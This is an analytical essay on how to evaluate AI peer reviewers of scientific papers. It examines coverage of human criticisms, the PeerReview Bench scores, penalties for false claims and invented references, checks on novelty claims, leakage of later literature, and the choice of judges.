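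Low coverage would matter less if the AI missed only trivial points, and there is some evidence for this. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one AI reviewer covered 36% of the fully positive human criticisms and 27% of all human criticisms. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, the GPT reviewer covered 46% of the human criticisms classed as essential, 34% of the recommended ones and 12% of the minor ones. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Claude Opus 4.7 caught every major human criticism on 17 of 20 computer-architecture papers. The three studies used different matching rules, so their coverage levels aren't comparable, but in each one coverage was higher for the more important criticisms.

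Replacing a reviewer is a different matter from adding one. Kim and colleagues simulated panels in which AI reviewers took the place of humans:

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Not fully positive | Fully positive and made by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

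They recommend two humans and one AI, which gave authors as many good, distinct criticisms as three humans did, and less to read. But the last column leaves out every good criticism that two or more reviewers made. If all three reviewers had found the leaked test data, that criticism would have added zero to the count instead of one. This penalises the all-AI panel most, because its members repeat each other so often. The simulation also never added an AI to a panel of three humans, which would measure added value most directly.

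### PeerReview Bench

Few research groups can afford 469 hours of expert time for every new model. Kim and colleagues therefore turned 78 of the papers into PeerReview Bench, a benchmark that scores an AI reviewer automatically. For each paper, it contains the human criticisms that experts rated fully positive, ten on average. The researchers dropped the other four papers because no human criticism of them qualified. An AI reviewer gets three scores:

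- Precision is the share of its criticisms that are fully positive, as rated by an AI judge in place of the experts.
- Recall is the share of the fully positive human criticisms that it also made, according to the same matcher as before.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
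| GPT-5.4, up to 15 criticisms | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
| Stanford reviewer, no limit | 59.8% | 45.4% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, up to 5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4, up to 5 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 5 | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% |

Recall depends a lot on how much a reviewer writes. Allowed up to five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 averaged only 3.6. If each could match only one of ten human criticisms, its recall on an average paper couldn't exceed 36%. Kim and colleagues say the best scores leave substantial room for improvement, but they give no score for a held-out human reviewer. To reach 100% recall, a reviewer would have to repeat every good point made by up to three specialists. One human covers only about a quarter of another's criticisms, so any human reviewer would fall far short of 100%.

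Recall has a more basic problem as a measure of added value, because it counts only what human reviewers said. Suppose that in the invented case, experts rate all four human criticisms fully positive (the small sample P, the missing comparison Q, the unclear method R and the overstated conclusion S). Of the AI's four criticisms, they rate Q and T fully positive, U incorrect and V marginal. The table also shows the results if the AI had not found T, or had repeated P instead.

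| The AI review contains | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, T, U, V (the original) | 2/4 | 1/4 | 33% |
| Q, U, V | 1/3 | 1/4 | 29% |
| Q, P, U, V | 2/4 | 2/4 | 50% |

Finding the leaked test data raises precision from 33% to 50%, but it can't raise recall, because no human mentioned the leak. The AI reviewer would have scored much better by repeating that the sample was small, which the authors already knew. Even if the AI dropped U and V and found ten more flaws as serious as T, its recall would still be 25%, so its F1 would be only 40% despite 100% precision.

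PeerReview Bench is therefore best read as two separate scores, precision for quality and recall for resemblance to the panel's best points. To measure what the AI adds, the researchers could report a third score, the number of fully positive criticisms per paper that match no human criticism. They already have the AI judge and the matcher needed to count these. In the invented case the number would be one, for T, and the reader could compare it with the two criticisms that weren't worth the authors' time.

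Pursuing recall can also make a review worse to read, because the easiest way to match more human criticisms is to make more criticisms. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) reports that when the AI system it describes was in its high-recall state, 96.3% of the concerns on its list had not yet been supported, narrowed or rejected. If the system doesn't sort through those concerns, the reviewed paper's authors have to.

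### Right about the paper, wrong about the field

Experts in the study by Kim and colleagues also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint (54 comments) was that an AI reviewer didn't know what was normal in the field. Experts also complained that an AI reviewer was too harsh or asked for things outside the paper's scope (46), called something missing when it was in the paper (37), repeated the other AI reviewers (28), was vague or wordy (24), or cited work that appeared after the manuscript (9).

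An AI reviewer can be unaware of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the analysis in a paper from an experiment at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, because the authors had not published the values they took from simulations. The expert agreed that the values weren't there, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. Claude criticised an ecology paper for making global projections from models that explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The ecologist who rated the criticism replied that 36% was impressive, and that the AI didn't understand how hard ecology is.

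The AI got the facts right in both criticisms but misjudged how much they mattered. The field may not always be right in such cases. Outsiders sometimes help a discipline by asking why it tolerates unreproducible results, and an editor might want to hear that question. But the criticism was useless as a request for revision, because the researchers revising a paper can't change CERN's policy.

Other studies also suggest that AI reviewers tend to be severe. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, when Claude and a human made the same criticism, Claude rated it at least as serious as the human did 83% of the time. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, AI reviewers attached a recommendation to nearly every weakness they found, while humans did so for 69% of theirs. The AI reviewers more often asked for new experiments or analyses, while the humans more often asked for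 a clarification or a change to the text. A new experiment can take months. Li points out that participants in the AAAI survey named weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive verbosity as the three main faults of AI reviews.

Experts complained a lot about the severity of the AI criticisms, yet rated them more significant than the human ones. This is partly because the complaints concern a minority of criticisms. The experts rated only 8% of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms not significant, half the figure for the top-rated human. The three rating questions also don't measure severity. They cover whether a criticism would help improve the paper, and a reviewer can make a helpful criticism while demanding far too much. One expert called a criticism by GPT-5.2 "harsh, but correct", and it could still be rated fully positive on the form.

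To deal with this, judges would answer a fourth question, which is whether the criticism requires more than the authors could reasonably do. Only someone who knows the field could answer it, which is a good reason to use specialists as judges.

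## How should false claims and invented references be penalised?

A criticism that asks too much of the authors can still be right about the paper, but U, the claim about error bars in the invented case, is wrong. How much U should count against the AI review depends mostly on the trouble it causes the people who read it.

### Kinds of false claim

Reviewers make at least four kinds of false claim, and a judge needs different material to check each one.

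| Kind | Example for the hospital paper | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The authors used one year of records (they used three) | One passage in the paper |
| False absence | U: the error bars are absent | The whole paper, with its supplementary files |
| Invented reference | A trial that nobody ever published has already shown this | A search for the cited work |
| Misreported reference | A real study tested the same model (it tested another) | The cited work itself |

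*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides false statements about a paper much more finely, starting from nine groups such as wrong numbers and exaggerations. The difference between a misreading and a false absence matters most to a hurried judge. A single passage refutes a false absence, but the judge may have to search the whole paper to find it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly claimed that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The expert replied with the line numbers where the paper gave an equation for that correction. Kim and colleagues blame the amount of material, because an AI reviewer with too many files to hold at once summarises some of them and loses details.

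A question can waste the authors' time in the same way. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls a criticism "misinformed" if it rests on a false premise, and a question misinformed if the paper under review already answers it.

The two kinds of bad reference can overlap. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the right venue but entirely wrong authors. It counts this reference as invented, although a reader could still find the work from its title.

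V, the typing error, doesn't belong in the table because it is true but trivial. A demand to repeat the study in ten more hospitals wouldn't belong there either, since it may be an unreasonable remedy for a real weakness in the paper. A judge who marks either as false will overstate how often the reviewer gets facts wrong.

### Four penalties

Suppose the judge knows that U is false. There are four common ways to make the review pay for it.

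A cap limits part of the score. In *ScholarPeer*, for example, human judges give a review a low mark for technical accuracy if it contains a major invented detail, such as the wrong type of neural network. The review can still score high on depth and the other dimensions, and the judge has to decide whether error bars are a major detail.

A floor gives the whole review the lowest score. For example, ScholarPeer's AI judge gives a 1 for a factual error or an invented reference.

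Under the third method, a false point gets no credit, but the rest of the review keeps its credit. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained an AI reviewer this way in *PaperCritic*. A point scores 1 if its premises are correct and it raises at least a moderate concern about a main claim of the paper or the evidence for that claim, and 0 otherwise. The review's precision is the average of these scores.

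The fourth method subtracts a penalty for each false point. Here are all four methods applied to the AI review and to the first human's review, which contains two true criticisms (P and Q). Each true criticism is worth 1, except V, which is worth 0.

| Penalty | AI review (Q, T, U, V) | First human (P, Q) | Better review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Low accuracy, depth up to 10 | 5 for both | Depends on the judge |
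| Floor | 1 | 5 | Human |
| Zero credit, points added up | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Zero credit, as a share | 2/4 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% | Human |
| Cost of 3 per false point | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 | Human |
| The same, with T worth 10 | 11 − 3 = 8 | 2 | AI |

The floor is the crudest of these, because it ignores T and adds no penalty for false claims after the first. A judge who applied it strictly would also give many reviews a 1. In King and Worthington's audit, 37% of Claude's reviews contained an error. If the same share of ScholarPeer's reviews had scored 1, the others would have needed an average of 9.1 to produce the published 6.12. ScholarPeer may make far fewer errors, but the study's own analysis includes cases in which it misread values in a paper's tables, and the AI judge very likely failed to penalise some of them.

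Giving false claims zero credit is gentler, but if the judge adds up the credit, a reviewer can include any number of doubtful points without risking a lower score. Scoring the share of points that earn credit fixes this, but trivial points (V) then lower the score as much as false ones (U). Subtracting a penalty for each false point separates the two, but somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be.

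### The break-even rate

Suppose a review makes *n* points, of which a share *p* are valid. Each valid point is worth *b* to the reader and each false one costs *c*. The review's value is

*n*[*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*]

which is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If the penalty for a false point equals the credit for a valid one, at least half of a review's points must be valid to avoid a negative score. If the penalty is three times the credit, the required share rises to 75%, and at nine times it rises to 90%.

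Trivial points are worth roughly nothing, so they can stay out of the count. That leaves Q, T and U in the invented case, and two of the three (67%) are valid. The review scored −1 in the table because this is below the break-even rate of 75%. If T is worth 10, the average valid point is worth 5.5 and the break-even rate drops to 3 / 8.5, or 35%.

The same arithmetic changes how the results of Kim and colleagues look. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 58.6% were fully positive (correct, significant and well supported) and 13.1% were incorrect or unclear. For the top-rated human, the figures were 47.8% and 6.4%. Counting everything else as neutral, the average GPT-5.2 criticism is worth more only while

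0.586*b* − 0.131*c* > 0.478*b* − 0.064*c*,

or while *c* is less than about 1.6 times *b*. A reader who minds false claims more than that should prefer the human's criticisms.

Only criticisms that no human reviewer made should count towards added value, since the authors have to deal with the others anyway. Of these, 48.1% were fully positive and 18.2% were incorrect or unclear. Excluding the neutral ones, 0.481 / (0.481 + 0.182), or 73%, were valid. If each invalid criticism counted as much as three valid ones, the AI's additions would do slightly more harm than good. If it counted as much as two, they would be worth having.

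### Who bears the cost

The harm to authors is mostly lost time. They can answer U in one sentence by pointing to the figure. An invented reference takes longer to answer, because they have to search for the work before they can say it doesn't exist, and even then they may wonder if they missed it.

An editor who believes a false claim may reject a sound paper. The chance of that depends on whether anyone corrects the claim first, so the total cost is roughly

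*c* = *h* + (1 − *d*)*m*

where *h* is the cost of answering the claim, *d* is the chance that someone corrects it before the decision, and *m* is the damage if nobody does. Say *h* is half the worth of a valid point and *m* is 20 times its worth. If authors can reply and corrections succeed 90% of the time, *c* is 2.5*b* and the break-even rate is 71%. If the editor decides without a reply and catches only half the errors, *c* is 10.5*b* and the rate is 91%. The same AI reviewer could therefore be useful to authors before submission and harmful to an editor making quick rejections.

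Some conferences also penalise the reviewer. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) quotes ICLR's 2026 guidelines, which call false claims in reviews "a code of ethics violation". That gives human reviewers a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't work for an AI review unless a person or organisation is accountable for it.

### How often reviews are wrong

Measured error rates vary enormously with what the checkers count as an error.

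| Study | What counted as wrong | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | An expert found the main point false, partly false or unclear | 7.7% of criticisms (top-rated reviewer), 20.9% (lowest-rated) | 13.8% to 18.1% |
| Duarte and colleagues | An AI judge found a plain falsehood about the paper | 0.32 per review | 0.03 to 0.17 per review |
| Ryu, Jang and colleagues | Experts found a false premise | 15.2% of weaknesses | Not measured |
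| Lin and colleagues | Human annotators found a claim that the paper contradicts or doesn't support | 20 errors in 1,161 reviews | Not measured |

Only the first two studies put human and AI reviews through the same check, and they seem to disagree about which are more accurate. This is partly because they used different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared the AI with the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, and GPT-5.2's rate of 13.8% is close to the midpoint of those reviewers' rates. Duarte and colleagues used all the human reviews of 30 ICLR papers. They also told their judge to pass any claim that could have come from misunderstanding or faulty reasoning, which excuses many of the mistakes that Kim's experts would have marked.

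Duarte and colleagues had expected the AI reviews to contain more falsehoods. They suggest that the AI reviews were more superficial and made fewer specific claims that could be wrong. The AI also did better in King and Worthington's audit, but that audit measured errors per claim, so making fewer claims can't explain the result.

False absences turn up in both AI and human reviews. The study by Kim and colleagues includes 37 expert comments on false absences in AI reviews, equal to 2.7% of the 1,377 expert ratings of AI criticisms. The true rate is probably higher because the comments were optional. This count doesn't cover human reviews, but people clearly make similar mistakes. Ryu, Jang and colleagues found that the reviewed papers already answered 26.4% of the questions in human ICLR reviews.

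How a study counts doubtful points can affect the error rate it reports more than who wrote the review. In the *PaperCritic* data, 45% of points from ICLR reviews were "not sound", three times the rate of false premises in *ReviewScore*. The *PaperCritic* figure mixes human and AI points, but it also includes points whose soundness was uncertain, while *ReviewScore* counted points as misinformed only if they fell in the two lowest levels of a five-point scale.

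Checking an old review against the wrong version of the paper can make correct criticisms look like errors. If a reviewer asks for a missing experiment and the authors add it, the request later looks like a false claim that the experiment was missing. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) describes giving the AI checker the authors' replies as well, as a partial remedy when only the latest version is available.

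### Checking claims automatically

Because experts' time is expensive, several groups have tried to automate these checks. Lin and colleagues used a language model to insert errors into human reviews, then tested whether other models could find them. GPT-5.2 classified 80% of single sentences correctly but only 58% of whole reviews, where guessing would give about 50%. After training on such examples, the smaller Qwen3-32B reached 94% on sentences and 90% on whole reviews.

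Real errors are much rarer than inserted ones, so the checker is less useful than those figures suggest. On the 1,161 genuine reviews, the trained model caught all 20 errors but had a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, about 252 of its 272 warnings (93%) were wrong. Some false alarms occurred because the reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

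Ryu, Jang and colleagues split each argument into its premises, including unstated ones. For example, a reviewer might write that an improvement may be due to chance because the paper has no error bars. If the paper does have them, the stated premise is false, but the unstated one, that readers need error bars to judge an improvement, is true. Models agreed more with experts when they checked each premise separately than when they judged the whole argument at once. Even so, eight leading models agreed only moderately with experts, with kappas of 0.3 to 0.4.

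Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with Kim and colleagues' experts 87.9% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but the experts judged so many criticisms correct that a checker that approved everything would have agreed with them at least as often.

References look easier to check, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) extracts each reference, identifies its parts, such as the title and authors, and matches them to a known publication. But *CiteAudit* (2026) reports that existing tools often struggle to catch invented references without also rejecting genuine ones. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and, after manual checks, could confirm only 30 as invented.

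Reference-checking tools were built for papers, where invented references are a growing problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. The tools could also check an AI review's references, but matching a title shows only that the work exists. Someone still has to read the work to check whether the review reports it correctly.

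### Missed errors and safe silence

A penalty works only if the judge notices the false claim, which is hard for judges who have only scanned the paper or never read it. Suppose a judge catches a share *q* of false claims and accepts the rest as valid. The average false claim then scores

(1 − *q*)*b* − *qc*

which is negative only if *q* is greater than *b* / (*b* + *c*). With *c* at three times *b*, a judge who catches fewer than a quarter of the false claims is rewarding the reviewer for making them.

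Wrongly rejecting valid points is just as damaging. If the judge rejects a quarter of them, the average valid point is worth 0.75*b* − 0.25 × 3*b*, which is zero. T is especially at risk because it is hard to confirm. Raising the penalty without improving the check would lower the average further.

Even with a perfect judge, a reviewer can avoid the penalty by saying very little. With a penalty of 3 per false point, the AI review in the invented case scores −1, while a review that mentioned only the typing error would score 0. The scale for ScholarPeer's AI judge has the same bias, because its two lowest levels put a useless review above one with a factual error.

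Ryu, Cho and colleagues show how strongly this affects an AI reviewer in training. Their standard setup rewarded the reviewer for both precision and recall (how much of a list of good criticisms it covered). They then removed parts of that reward.

| Training reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| No reward for coverage | 65.0% | 10.3% |
| No check for false premises | 13.1% | 53.0% |

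Removing the reward for coverage made the reviewer more reliable, but it missed nearly everything on the list. Removing the check for false premises instead left coverage about the same, but only about one in eight of the reviewer's points was any good.

A scoring rule can discourage silence by also subtracting points for each serious problem a review misses. Suppose experts consider the overstated conclusion (S) and the leaked data (T) serious, and each omission loses 2 points. The AI review missed S, so its score falls from −1 to −3. The first human review missed both, so its score falls from 2 to −2. The review that raised only the typing error also missed both, so it falls from 0 to −4 and now comes last.

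The list of serious problems must draw on more than the human reviews, or the human would not be penalised for missing T. Ryu, Cho and colleagues drew theirs from both human and AI reviews. They acknowledge that no such list is complete, so a criticism that is not on it may still be right.

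## How can a judge check what a review says about novelty?

A judge can settle most claims about a paper by reading it, but whether the paper is new depends on everything else anyone has published, which nobody has read in full. The judge also has to decide how much a paper must differ from earlier work to count as a contribution, and experts disagree about that even when they know the same literature.

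Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, compared what human reviewers of the same ICLR 2025 submissions wrote about novelty, and found that two reviewers reached the same conclusion 62.8% of the time. Some reviewers judged the paper as a whole and others judged each claimed contribution separately, so they may have been answering different questions. A judge also has no agreed set of correct answers to check a review against. *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025) notes that no standard dataset covers novelty in theory, method and results.

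### ScholarPeer's procedure

In *ScholarPeer*, novelty and significance share one score from 1 to 10. The AI judge's prompt gives the fuller set of steps:

1. List what the paper and its reviews claim is new.
2. Turn each claim into a search query, restricted to work from before the cut-off date.
3. Search the field's leading conferences and preprints.
4. Compare the AI review and the human reviews with what the search found.
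5. Record the title, venue and year of every outside paper used.

An AI review scores high if it cites real earlier work that limits the paper's novelty and that the human reviewers missed. It scores low if it calls derivative work highly novel or, under the guidelines for human judges, if it invents citations. Human judges may search the web but don't have to.

The two versions define the cut-off date differently. Human judges must ignore anything that appeared after the paper's submission, while the AI judge's prompt describes the cut-off as the paper's publication date. The gap between these dates may be a few weeks if publication means posting the manuscript online, but it could easily be a year for a journal article. In a fast-moving field, a year of extra literature can make original work look derivative. The submission date is fairer, though a paper that came out the day before would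 still count against authors who could hardly have known about it.

### Real, early enough and relevant

Suppose the invented paper on hospital readmissions also claims to be the first to predict readmission from nurses' notes, and an AI review disputes this by citing earlier work. The judge has to check separately whether the cited work exists, whether it appeared early enough to count as prior work, and whether it did predict readmission from nurses' notes.

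| What the AI review cites | Exists? | In time? | Anticipates the claim? | What the criticism is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A study that predicted readmission from nurses' notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It limits the paper's novelty |
| A study that predicted deaths from nurses' notes | Yes | Yes | No | The authors should perhaps cite it |
| A readmission study posted three months after submission | Yes | No | No, it came later | Nothing, for this purpose |
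| A study that nobody wrote | No | – | – | It is a false claim |

A hurried judge is most likely to misjudge the study of deaths. It appears in a search, its date is right and its title looks close, so the judge may give the review full credit for disproving a claim that the study doesn't contradict. To measure added value, the judge also has to check whether a human reviewer had already mentioned the work or the paper's reference list already included it.

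A worked example in *ScholarPeer* shows how hard it is to check relevance. The paper under review estimates the effects of treatments that vary continuously, such as drug doses. Its authors claimed that no existing method corrected precisely for selection bias, the problem that people who get a high dose differ from those who get a low one. They argued that earlier methods adjusted for all of a patient's characteristics together, when they should have separated them by the role each plays. ScholarPeer objected in its review that two papers from 2022 also dealt with this bias for continuous treatments. The AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found both papers, declared the authors' claim false and called the omission a fatal flaw.

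Both papers were real and on the right subject, and the authors probably should have compared their method with them. But the judge did not say whether either paper separated the characteristics by role, which was the point of the claim. ScholarPeer's own history of the field included two other methods, from 2023 and 2024, that did separate them. These seem to be much closer precedents, if they came out in time, but the review cited neither.

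### How later knowledge gets in

Most studies test AI reviewers on papers that are months or years old. Later work, which the original reviewers could not have seen, can influence the result through the AI reviewer's training data, its search results and the judge.

Training data is the hardest of these to check, because a model can use what it learned without citing anything. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed an early paper that used a language model to represent polymers. It objected that the authors had not followed the established practice of retraining the model for each task. The expert replied that the paper "needs to be seen in historical context", since that practice had matured only later. The review cited nothing whose date would have revealed the problem.

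In another case, Claude did cite its evidence. It criticised a 2022 paper on neural networks in quantum physics because a 2024 study had found that the method did not consistently improve on an older one. Claude may have remembered the study from training or found it by searching, since the researchers' block on the publisher's sites didn't cover later papers published elsewhere. The expert accepted Claude's claims themselves but marked the criticism incorrect because the study appeared two years after the paper. A less attentive expert might have marked it correct, so later knowledge can lower or raise an AI reviewer's score, depending on whether the judge notices the date.

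The nine expert comments about later work are probably an undercount of the problem, because experts had to notice the dates to comment on it. Kim and colleagues regard the problem as an artefact of their test, because no later literature exists when an AI reviews a new submission.

The same defence applies to the reviewer that Jiang and Ng built at Stanford. According to *ScholarPeer*, it frequently cited papers published months or years after the cut-off, such as work from 2025 in a review of a 2024 paper. A language model wrote that summary from the AI judge's explanations, and no count supports "frequently". The comparison was also uneven, because ScholarPeer's prompts repeatedly state the cut-off date, while outsiders can use the Stanford reviewer only through its website and can't change its prompts. ScholarPeer won the comparison on novelty and significance for 60% of the 50 papers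 and lost it for 34%. Some of that lead may come from the Stanford reviewer's citations of later papers, which wouldn't be a problem for an author uploading a new draft.

A judge's own hindsight is harder to notice. An idea from 2020 that is now widely used may look obvious, or more important than anyone could have known at the time. Telling judges to ignore later papers stops them from citing them, but doesn't make them forget what they know. An AI judge has the same problem, and *ScholarPeer* asked one to assess papers going back to 2020.

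### Keeping it out

Filtering search results by date is the simplest precaution. Afzal and colleagues removed everything published after the submission. They also removed any result that shared the submission's exact title, so that their system would not mistake the authors' own preprint for someone else's earlier work. This filter would miss a preprint with a different title. The public AI reviewer that Kim and colleagues released can label its citations by date and remove those later than a date the user sets.

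A filter can't remove what a model learned in training, so the papers should be newer than its training data. Afzal and colleagues used GPT-4.1, whose training data ended on June 1, 2024, to assess 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. Only 11 of the papers (6%) had appeared online as preprints before that date. The training data of a 2026 model may include all 182 papers, their reviews and the work that built on them, so each new model, whether it serves as reviewer or judge, needs a new set of papers.

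The cleanest design is to run the AI reviewer on live submissions while the human panel reviews them, as the AAAI conference did. No later work exists yet, and a judge who rates the reviews soon afterwards has little hindsight to set aside. If the papers must be old, researchers can at least give the judge a file of the closest literature as it stood at the cut-off. Before scoring, they can also remove citations to work published after the cut-off and report how many there were, because penalising those citations as errors would measure a fault that mostly disappears in real use.

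### Which mistakes cost points

The guidelines for human judges in *ScholarPeer* begin with a neutral question, whether the AI correctly identified the paper's novelty. But their only example of a high score is a review that finds work limiting that novelty. They offer no similar credit for a review that shows a paper is new when a human panel doubts it.

Suppose that 40 of 100 papers are derivative. A reviewer gains a point for recognising a derivative paper, loses one for calling it new, and scores zero on the 60 new papers, whatever the verdict. The last column gives the new papers equal weight.

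| AI reviewer | Points for derivative papers only | Points for all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40 | 100 |
| Calls every paper derivative | 40 | −20 |
| Calls every paper new | −40 | 20 |

If reviewers earn points only for identifying derivative papers, one that rejects every claim of novelty scores as well as one that is always right. In practice it would have to cite real papers, but loosely related ones are easy to find. The AI judge's prompt is somewhat more balanced. It instructs the judge to decide which assessment better fits the state of the field at the time, and it allows a 10 for an insight that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. An editor should want help recognizing both original and derivative papers, since rejecting an original paper is as much a mistake as publishing a derivative one.

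Checking novelty claims by searching the literature can favour reviews that call a paper new. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, scores claims about novelty by how well the retrieved literature supports them. A claim that a paper is new counts as supported if the search finds no close match, while a claim that it is not new needs a specific earlier paper. For every reviewer, human or AI, claims that a paper was new had stronger support than claims that it was not. SEA, an AI reviewer trained on existing reviews, scored highest, at 0.854 compared with 0.802 for human reviews. It called the contribution new in 83% of its claims about novelty, compared with 62% for humans and 41% for DeepReview, another AI reviewer.

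Finding nothing is weak evidence unless the search is good. Suppose half of all papers have a true precedent, and a search finds it 60% of the time. When the search comes back empty, the chance that a precedent exists anyway is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%.

If the search finds 90% of precedents, the chance falls to 9%. ScholarPeer instructs its model to rate novelty as high if it finds no significant earlier work, so a poor search would make its novelty ratings too high. Researchers could test the search tool by giving it papers with known precedents and counting how many of those precedents it finds.

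### How well AI reviewers assess novelty

Older AI reviewers, working from the paper alone, readily praised novelty and almost never questioned it. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) had eight models review 685 papers that ICLR rejected between 2021 and 2024. They took the experts' main points from the meta-review, the summary a senior reviewer writes to justify the decision. A model then labelled each strength and weakness by the part of the paper it concerned and by aspect, such as novelty, validity or clarity.

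For strengths, the models' attention to novelty matched the experts' fairly well, with an F1 of 0.66 for each of the three models reported in detail. For weaknesses, the F1 for novelty was 0.12 for DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini and 0.01 for Llama-405B, compared with 0.95 for validity. The models also recommended rejecting only 0.7% to 28% of these papers, all of which the conference had rejected.

The study measured what the reviews focused on, not whether their judgments were correct. A model that called a paper unoriginal for a bad reason would still have matched an expert who did so for a good one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Shin and colleagues did not try other prompts, so the results are weak evidence about a current AI reviewer with a search tool and instructions to look for precedents. They do show what a model may leave out if nobody asks for it.

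Other studies also found AI reviewers generous. In *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper*, language models gave papers the highest novelty score regardless of the experts' scores. *NovBench* (2026) found that GPT-4o reliably identified a paper's main contribution but often missed some of the others. It also found that general-purpose models wrote more favourable assessments than models trained on peer reviews, which were sometimes so critical that they invented faults. This is hard to reconcile with SEA's 83% in *PRISM*, because the trained model that *NovBench* examined most closely came from the same project as SEA. Training on human reviews evidently doesn't shift every model's assessments in the same direction.

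Afzal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of AI and human judgments of novelty. They chose ICLR papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length, and a human annotator marked the relevant sentences. Their system collected the works that each paper cited, ran five further searches and kept the 20 closest results. GPT-4.1 then compared each claimed contribution with that literature and wrote a one-paragraph assessment. A shift is positive if the assessment was more favourable than the human reviewer's and negative if it was less favourable.

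| Compared with a human reviewer | Same conclusion | Similar reasoning | Positive shift | Negative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new system | 75.3% | 86.5% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| Another human reviewer | 62.8% | 65.1% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepReviewer | 51.5% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 46.8% | 42.4% | 6.3% | 15.3% |

The system agreed with reviewers more often than they agreed with one another, but that doesn't show that it judges novelty better. Suppose there are two possible conclusions and each reviewer independently has a 75.3% chance of holding the majority view. Two reviewers will then agree 0.753² + 0.247² = 62.8% of the time, and a system that always gives the majority view will agree with each of them 75.3% of the time. These figures match those in the table. The system may just be good at giving the majority view, including when most reviewers have missed the same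 precedent.

The figure for reasoning, 86.5%, is too high for that explanation. If reviewers form their views independently, a system that always gives the most common reasoning can match them at most √0.651, or 81%, of the time. GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, turned the reviewers' scattered comments into connected prose and judged the match, so it may have been too lenient on its own work. Afzal and colleagues also designed their prompts after studying the same 182 papers. When the system and a reviewer disagreed, the system was about five times as likely as the reviewer to be the more favourable. It could therefore score well on agreement and still miss the objections an editor most needs to hear.

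AI judges can also overrate novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) tested them on research questions rather than reviews. The AI judges rated model-generated questions as highly novel on every measure, but experts in the field preferred questions taken from real papers, which they found broader and less obvious. When the researchers asked the AI judges how narrow each question was, though, the answers agreed closely with the experts' view of which questions were obvious. A judge of reviews might likewise do better with a more specific question than "Is this paper novel?", such as "Which earlier paper is closest, and what does this one do that the earlier one didn't?"

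## Who should judge, and can they be kept from knowing which review is the AI's?

Authors, editors and outside experts have all judged AI reviews against human ones, and the studies disagree about which reviews are better. One possible reason is that these judges know different things about a paper and want different things from a review.

### What each judge knows and wants

Authors know their paper better than anyone. In the invented hospital paper, they would see at once that the AI was wrong about the error bars (U), because they drew them. But they also have to respond to the review. Fixing the leaked test data (T) would mean rerunning the experiment and perhaps losing the main result, while the typing error (V) takes a minute to fix. Li concedes that authors may pick the review that requires less work, but thinks a lengthy review that misses the core scientific issues is far worse.

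Authors also prefer reviews that favour their papers. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, measured this at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, where 7,740 volunteers rated 9,870 reviews from 1 to 7. They matched 418 pairs of ratings in which an author rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had similar ratings from non-authors. On average, authors rated the rejecting review 1.4 points lower. Ratings by the paper's other reviewers, by senior committee members and by outsiders from the same field showed no strong trend of this kind.

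Editors have read many reviews and know what helps them decide. In the hospital case, an editor would probably value T most, since it could settle whether to publish. But an editor who hasn't read the paper closely can't tell that T is true and U is false. Editors who struggle to find referees also have a reason to welcome an AI reviewer that answers within minutes.

Outside experts can check both claims and have no stake in the paper, but the work takes a lot of their time. The scientists who rated criticisms for Kim and colleagues spent almost six hours per paper.

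Judges of every kind disagree a good deal. When two people in the NeurIPS study had rated the same two reviews, they put them in opposite orders about 30% of the time, leaving out ties. Guessing would give 50%. Goldberg and colleagues applied Cortes and Lawrence's model of conference scores to these ratings. Individual opinions varied 1.47 times as much as shared quality, compared with about 1.0 times for papers. If *k* judges each rate every review and the researchers average their ratings, shared quality accounts for

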